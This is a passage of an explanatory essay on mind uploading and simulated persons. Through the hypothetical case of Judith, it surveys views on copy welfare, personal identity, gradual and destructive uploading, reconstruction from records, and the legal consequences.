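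Letting copies withdraw makes the result less informative. Suppose a hundred of a thousand copies withdraw, and 80% of the other 900 refuse to sell. The share of all thousand who would refuse could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, because the hundred who withdrew might all have agreed to sell or all have refused. A copy might also ask to continue past its hour, and Judith's agreement to deletion doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to.

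Caution is another response to the uncertainty. Seth argues that nobody should set out to create conscious machines for their own sake, because this could cause suffering on a huge scale that people might not recognise. But he also says that protecting machines that feel nothing takes attention and resources away from people and animals. People who ignore machines that seem to suffer, though, may become more callous towards real suffering.

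Researchers could take precautions in case the copies are conscious and still get useful answers. Judith's brother needs to know only whether she would probably refuse, not her exact chance of refusing to within 2.5 percentage points. If that chance is 80%, there is a 99.7% chance that a majority of 20 copies would refuse. Using 20 copies instead of a thousand cuts the total running time from 1,000 hours to 20. The laboratory could also save those 20 copies afterwards instead of deleting them, and stop any copy that asked to be stopped.

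Caution is harder when the simulated person is meant to reflect for centuries. Proposals such as Christiano's only require an AI to estimate what that person would conclude, but an AI that did this by running a detailed enough simulation might create the person anyway. Caution will be even harder with the first human emulations, because researchers will have to run them to find out whether they work. An emulation with faults in its circuits for pain or fear might suffer in ways the original person never did.

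## Whether the simulation would be the same person

Suppose Judith's ship has sunk, and the laboratory's copy of her is conscious and works properly. Her brother hears her voice from a loudspeaker. He might be hearing his sister, or someone new who has his sister's memories.

Two things are *qualitatively identical* if they are exactly alike, as two new coins might be. They are *numerically identical* if they are one and the same thing, like the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Judith at seventy is numerically identical to Judith at thirty, but not much like her. A perfect copy of Judith would be exactly like her, but might not be numerically identical to her. Numerical identity also follows the rule that if *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*, then *y* = *z*. Much of the trouble with copying people comes from this rule, because two copies could both be Judith only if they were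 numerically identical to each other.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines two societies that each own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants a replica to question about his philosophy. It doesn't want to bring back the real Wittgenstein, who might find the questioning traumatic and has suffered enough. The Austrian society does want the real Wittgenstein back, to attract visitors. But both would load the same data into the same kind of computer. If that is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British would bring him back too, and nobody can explain how making a replica would differ from resurrecting the original.

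### Ways of uploading

Chalmers distinguishes several kinds of uploading, which can be combined:

- *Gradual* uploading replaces a brain piece by piece with artificial parts that do the same work.
- *Instant* uploading scans the whole brain and starts the copy at once, while *delayed* uploading starts it later.
- *Destructive* uploading destroys the original brain, and *nondestructive* uploading leaves it unharmed.
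- *Reconstructive* uploading rebuilds the mind from records.

Judith went to sea after the laboratory scanned her last year, so her scan was nondestructive. If nobody ran the copy until the ship sank, it was also delayed.

Whether she survives any of these depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the *psychological view*, a later person is Judith if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character link that person to her, and her earlier mental states help to cause the later ones. The view relies on chains because direct memory fades. If Judith keeps 60% of her memories from each decade to the next, then at seventy she has only about 13% of the memories she had at thirty (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), but each decade is well connected to the one before.

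People who hold this view disagree about which causes count. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes a wide version, which accepts any cause, from a narrow one, which requires a continuing brain to carry the mental states forward.

On the *biological view*, which Olson defends, Judith is an animal and exists for as long as that animal does. A scan doesn't turn the animal into information and move it into a computer, whether or not it harms the animal. On Robert Nozick's *closest-continuer view*, Judith is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided it continues her closely enough. On *further-fact views*, identity depends on something beyond the brain and its psychology, such as a soul. Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what people should care about, even where it doesn't amount to identity.

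| View | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | Nondestructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, any cause | she survives | she survives as the copy | both have a claim to be her |
| Psychological, same brain | she survives if it is slow enough | she dies | she stays in her body |
| Biological | she survives while her body lives | she dies | she stays in her body |
| Closest continuer | she survives | she survives as the copy | she stays in her body |
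| Further fact | depends on the further fact | depends on the further fact | depends on the further fact |
| Parfit | what matters continues | what matters continues | what matters continues in both |

Delay makes little difference to most of these conclusions. But on the biological view, reviving a preserved brain might be like waking Judith from a coma, while scanning that brain would only produce a copy.

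Philosophers are divided on personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view, 17% a biological one and 12% a further-fact view. Respondents also considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of all respondents, 38% said the traveller survives and 31% said the traveller dies. Even among those who favoured a psychological view, 22% said the traveller dies.

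### The case against the copy

Chalmers sets out an argument that destructive uploading is death. Applied to Judith, it runs:

1. If the laboratory copies Judith without harming her, the copy is not Judith.
2. If the copy isn't Judith when the original survives, it isn't Judith when the copying destroys the original.
3. So a copy made by destroying the original is not Judith.

The first premise is hard to deny. After a harmless scan, Judith drives home while the copy stays in the laboratory. If the copy were also Judith, by the rule of identity it would be the woman in the car, and it plainly isn't.

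The second premise seems plausible because the laboratory makes the copy in the same way in both cases, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn somebody in the next room into Judith. Closest-continuer theorists reject this premise because they think the copy fails to be Judith only when a better candidate exists.

Suppose a radio report says that the ship has sunk, and the laboratory starts the copy. On this view, the copy is Judith if she has drowned, but someone else if she is still alive on a raft. The copy has the same hardware, memories and experiences in either case, so it could learn who it is only by finding out whether Judith drowned. Whether someone is a widow also depends on what has happened to another person, but most people would not expect their own existence to depend on that.

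Chalmers thinks defenders of uploading have a better reply, which treats nondestructive copying as a case of one person dividing into two.

### The case for the copy

The argument on the other side starts from slow repairs:

1. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Judith's brain with circuits that do exactly the same work. The patient after each operation is the same person as the patient before it.
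2. If so, the patient after 100 months is the Judith who had the first operation.
3. So Judith survives gradual replacement.
4. If she survives gradual replacement, she survives the replacement of her whole brain at once.
5. So she survives instant destructive uploading.

If 1% seems too much, the surgeons could replace one neuron at a time. Anyone who rejects premise 1 would then have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, although everyone loses neurons. Chalmers adds that Judith could be awake throughout. If her consciousness continues without a break, he considers that very strong evidence that she remains the same person.

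An opponent can compare the argument to the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, Judith's survival may become partial or indeterminate at some point during the replacement. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain is also replaced over the years, so if gradual replacement slowly kills Judith, this ordinary replacement may be slowly killing everyone.

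Premise 4 is easier to attack. Chalmers supports it by imagining the process shortened from months to hours, minutes and then seconds, with no obvious point at which the person would stop surviving. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that any limit on the speed would be arbitrary. Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary objects. A ship whose owners replace one plank a month is still the same ship, but if they replace every plank in an instant, they have a new one.

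He explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's own earlier states bring about its later ones. Suppose an object has 100 parts and replaces *r* of them in each unit of time, and a new part takes three units to become an established part of the whole. At any moment, 3*r* parts are still new. The share of the object's next state that comes from established parts is therefore

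1 − 3*r*/100

for as long as 3*r* is no more than 100. Replacing one part at a time gives 97%, five parts 85%, and ten parts 70%. If all 100 parts change at once, the share is zero, and the old object has done nothing to carry itself forward.

The model shows how speed could matter, but only by assuming that new parts need time to settle in. A chip that perfectly duplicates a neuron does the neuron's work from its first signal, so it isn't obvious why it should count as foreign even briefly. Even without that assumption, instant replacement differs from gradual replacement because it leaves no old parts for the new ones to join. Weber accepts that at some speeds it may be indeterminate whether the patient survives, and that people find this much harder to believe about themselves than about a ship.

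In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) objects that gradual uploading isn't uploading at all, just as slowly replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper isn't faxing it. Weber calls this a dispute about words, but it makes a practical difference to Judith. If surgeons had given her a silicon brain piece by piece, she would have taken it to sea, and it would have sunk with her body.

Some versions of gradual uploading transfer the work of each replaced part of the brain by radio to a computer elsewhere. Judith's mental activity could then move ashore without stopping, which makes Goldwater's comparison with repairing a sheet of paper less convincing.

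The philosophers Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider argued that even a slow upload must include a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new system comes into being. According to Goldwater, Chalmers replied that a system that goes from 100% biological to 99%, and so on, has no such moment. The two sides seem to have had different procedures in mind. Corabi and Schneider's point is much stronger for a scan that sits in storage before anyone runs it. They also argued that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. Olson says he can't follow their argument against gaps, though he too suspects that gaps are impossible, because an object that has stopped existing can't cause itself to continue.

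### One person, two continuers

In Parfit's best-known case, surgeons divide Judith's brain and put each half into a different body. People can live with only half their brain, so if only the left half had survived the operation, most of us would say that Judith had too. But both halves survive, and two women wake up, each remembering her life. Judith can't be both of them, because they are two people and she is one, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. The remaining option is that she is neither, which means she died even though both transplants succeeded.

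Parfit accepted that she is neither of them, but denied that this is as bad as dying, because her relation to each woman includes everything that would have mattered if only one had woken. He concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. On this view, Judith needn't worry about whether the copy is strictly her, as long as it continues her memories, intentions and character.

Many supporters of the psychological view say instead that psychological continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. Olson points out that nondestructive copying would then be fatal, because it creates a second person who is psychologically continuous with the original. If Martians secretly scanned someone's brain while they were talking and ran the copy, that person would cease to exist, and somebody new would finish the sentence without noticing. A theorist could avoid this by saying that the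 candidate with the original body is the original person. But the theory is meant to show that people can survive without their bodies, so its supporters would have to explain why the body matters when there are two candidates.

Michael Cerullo argued in 2015 that consciousness can continue in both branches. His evidence includes patients who have had most of the connections between the two halves of their brain surgically cut. In tests, these patients can behave as if each half had its own mind, though researchers dispute how divided their consciousness is. Cerullo suggests that a stream of consciousness continues in any later being that has at least half of the original mind's psychological structure. He chose half as a cautious estimate and expects a better theory of consciousness to provide the true figure.

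Cerullo also imagines a machine that switches Judith's brain back and forth between neurons and equivalent chips every 30 milliseconds, faster than people can perceive. If changing to chips ended one person and created another, new people would keep appearing in the middle of a single moment of experience, and nobody, including Judith, could report anything odd, a result he considers absurd.

But if Judith's stream continues in both the copy and the woman in the car, and they are two people, they can't both be numerically identical to her, so continuing her stream can't be the same as being her. William Bauer replied in 2017 that Cerullo's theory lacks sufficient support and interprets these cases no better than Parfit's does.

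David Lewis found a way to keep identity. If people are made of stages spread out in time, as a railway line is made of stretches of track, two people could share their early stages and separate later. There would have been two Judiths all along, though nobody could have told them apart before the scan.

Olson tests Parfit's conclusion by imagining that kidnappers will scan him, then torture either the man with his body or the computer copy, and that they let him choose which. If copying preserved everything that matters, he should have no preference. But Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish, he wouldn't care what happened to it. The copy, though, would remember making that choice and would presumably regret it. Olson isn't very confident in the argument, since his reactions may be a poor guide to his own interests.

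### Books, paintings and people

Olson thinks the puzzles about branching are symptoms of a more basic problem. He holds that people are material things, and that a material thing can change all its matter over time but not all at once. On his view, a person can no more be sent to a computer as information than a shoe can be sent by telegraph. If a computer could contain a person after receiving only information about her, then in principle somebody could also send her as a written description.

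Goldwater reaches a related conclusion by comparing novels with paintings. A novel survives if a library scans it and the paper copies then burn, but if a museum scans a painting and the canvas burns, only an image of the painting survives. Goldwater argues that this is because a novel is an *abstract object*, which can exist in many copies at once, while a painting is one particular thing. Uploading transmits information, so a person could survive it only by being like the novel. But then a thousand copies of Judith would all be Judith, and her original body would have no better claim to being her than the rest. Goldwater doesn't say whether people are abstract objects, only that they would have to be to survive uploading.

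Olson replies that patterns can't think or change. A circle of chairs can become a square, but the circular pattern doesn't become square; the chairs stop having it. Judith is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, so Olson concludes that she can't be a pattern. Goldwater answers that abstract things can change, as novels do when authors revise them. Goldwater adds that someone who thinks persons are abstract could say that their bodies do the acting. Someone who believes in souls might likewise say that Judith runs, although strictly only her body does.

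Hauskeller objects that the comparison with books leaves out the reader. Two people absorbed in the same page may be thinking exactly the same thing, but they are still two people.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, proposes a compromise using the distinction between *types* and *tokens*. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Walker holds that destructive uploading destroys the token of Judith, her particular body, but preserves the type. Walker therefore agrees with people who fear the scanner that it would destroy something, but thinks losing the token might be worth it.

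Walker imagines someone who will have a severe stroke tonight and survive with a poor memory and reduced intelligence. Aliens can make an exact replica, except with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker asked would rather the replica lived. The sample was informal, and some respondents may have been thinking of their families, though Walker tries to exclude this by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish.

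Walker's view faces a difficulty because Judith changes every day, while *Hamlet* stays the same. If her type includes all her memories, she becomes a different type whenever she forms a new one. If it includes only her general character and the outline of her life, a stranger who resembled her closely enough could also be a token of it. Walker could add that a token must descend from Judith in the right way, but then belonging to the type would no longer be enough to make someone Judith, and he would have to say which kinds of descent count.

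### What other people accept

Walker also imagines that aliens have been replacing everybody's body with an exact replica each night, and that scientists have just found out. Very few people would conclude that they were born this morning and had no claim to their driving licences. This suggests that bodies matter less to personal identity than people suppose, but it may show only how people would behave, not whether they would be the same people.

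Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, think that whether an upload is the same person depends largely on how people treat it. They separate the question of whether I will continue from the question of whether others should treat the upload as having the same relationships, rights and duties. The second depends heavily on collective belief, just as someone can be prime minister only if enough people accept the procedure that produced the result.

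Bamford and Danaher compare uploading to the succession of the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists identify a child as the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, partly by whether he recognises his predecessor's possessions and friends. The predecessor's disciples then raise the child in the role. He acquires, by word of mouth, memories of a life he didn't live in that body, and he learns to act as others expect. Bamford and Danaher argue that upbringing and shared belief shape who the child thinks he is, as well as who others say he is, and this argument doesn't require readers to believe in reincarnation.

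Other people also store some of a person's memories. Scott Bolzan lost access to his past through amnesia, and those around him helped him, with great effort, to take up his old identity again. Another man with amnesia, who became known as Benjaman Kyle, had nobody to help him in this way and had to build a new identity.

The two authors disagree about how far to take this. One holds that there is no objective truth about who someone is, only beliefs about it. The other thinks that a hermit who had never met anybody would still have some identity, though an impoverished one.

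The weaker position seems right about much of what Judith's family will have to settle. A court could decide who may sign for her half of the farm without resolving the metaphysical question. But an impostor who convinced the whole village that she was Judith would be treated as Judith without being her. And if Judith is afraid that she wouldn't survive a destructive scan, her neighbours' agreement to say that she had survived wouldn't reassure her.

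### A mind rebuilt from letters

If the laboratory had never scanned Judith, a superintelligent program might still rebuild her from her letters. Chalmers thinks people's views of reconstruction will mostly follow their views of ordinary uploading. When the records are brain scans, he sees the long delay as the main difference. Reconstruction from letters also differs in the causal path from the person to the copy.

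On the wide psychological view, documents can form part of the causal chain. Judith remembers her father's funeral and writes about it in a letter, and the rebuilt Judith recalls the funeral because of what she wrote. But a biographer who reads the letter also learns of the funeral because of Judith's memory, without becoming Judith. The rebuilt Judith would have to remember the funeral as something that happened to her, and the memory would have to work with her other memories and feelings roughly as the original did. A scan might copy all of this, but a letter contains only the part that Judith put into words, and the program has to invent the rest.

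Where the records have gaps, the program fills them using information about other people. Suppose it guesses the code to Judith's safe and happens to be right. The rebuilt Judith now "remembers" the right code, but that memory didn't come from the real Judith's. The same is true of any attitude the program gives her because most farmers have it. A reconstruction could therefore resemble Judith closely, through luck or good statistics, even if much of its mind came from information about other people. Cerullo's half-the-structure test doesn't apply to such a reconstruction either, because he assumes that the later mind consists only of parts of the earlier one.

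On the narrow psychological view and the biological view, a reconstruction from letters cannot be the same person, because neither the brain nor the body continues. A closest-continuer theorist might accept the rebuilt Judith as Judith if there is no better candidate, but would first have to decide whether she is close enough to the original.

No theory gives a precise limit on how much memory someone can lose and remain the same person. Cases of severe amnesia suggest that a living person can lose a lot, since few would deny that Bolzan was the same man after his memory loss. But he still had the same body and most of the same brain. A reconstruction has only its psychology to connect it to Judith, so a memory gap that wouldn't matter in a patient could matter a great deal in a copy.

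Even a perfect scan leaves a gap if it is old. Judith's copy continues her as she was when scanned, and it remembers nothing from the year between the scan and the shipwreck. Walker compares uploads to backup files, so that after an accident somebody loads the latest backup into a new robotic body. Someone who lost a year's memories to a head injury would still be alive, so perhaps Judith is too. But the injured patient is continuous with the person who lived through the missing year, while nothing in Judith's copy comes from hers. If someone had told her as the ship sank that a copy from last year was safe, she might reasonably have felt that it was too late for her.

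Numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, because the copy and Judith are either one person or two, though Weber allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate which. Resemblance and psychological continuity do come in degrees, and so does survival if Parfit is right about what matters. A reconstruction with a third of Judith's memories would then preserve some of what she cared about, and a better one would preserve more. Parfit's view has an advantage for reconstruction because nobody has to identify a single memory whose loss would make Judith someone else.

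Today's digital twins aren't close to being the same person as the people they simulate, because they miss most of what is particular to a person. They could qualify only on a strong social view of identity, since enough people might someday agree to treat such a program as the dead person. That possibility is a reason to doubt the view.

### When it has to be Judith

For many purposes, a simulation only needs to be like the person. The British society could learn as much from a replica of Wittgenstein as from Wittgenstein himself if the replica answered as he would. A simulation used to predict what Judith would do, or to act as her delegate, doesn't have to be her either.

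Ownership seems to depend on whether the copy is the same person as Judith, because if it is, it already owns her half of the farm. But if the law allowed copies to own property, Judith could leave her share to the copy in her will, and the copy would then own it whether or not it was her.

Punishment is harder to arrange in advance. Walker imagines a killer who believes that people survive replication. He commits a murder, steps into a machine that destroys his body and makes a new one, and then argues that he was born after the crime. If the law accepted this argument, such murders would become attractive, so Walker argues that the law should treat psychological continuers as the same person. A legislature could instead make replicas answer for their originals' crimes without deciding whether they are the same people, but it would have to justify punishing someone who may be a new and innocent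 person. A copy from a scan made before the killer had thought of the murder would have a much better defence than one made after the crime.

If Judith is deciding whether to undergo a destructive scan, hoping to wake up afterwards, no legal arrangement can replace identity, unless Parfit is right that she can survive in every way that matters without being the same person as the copy. Suppose she is healthy and expects to live another 20 years, and the copy would run for 100. If she cared only about her expected years of life, she should accept once the chance that the copy would be her exceeds 20%. Few people would stake their lives on that calculation. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive but says he would still hesitate, though he would be happy to have the gradual version of the procedure. If Judith had only a day to live, almost any chance would be enough, and her remaining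 reasons to refuse would be the cost and the possibility that the copy would suffer.
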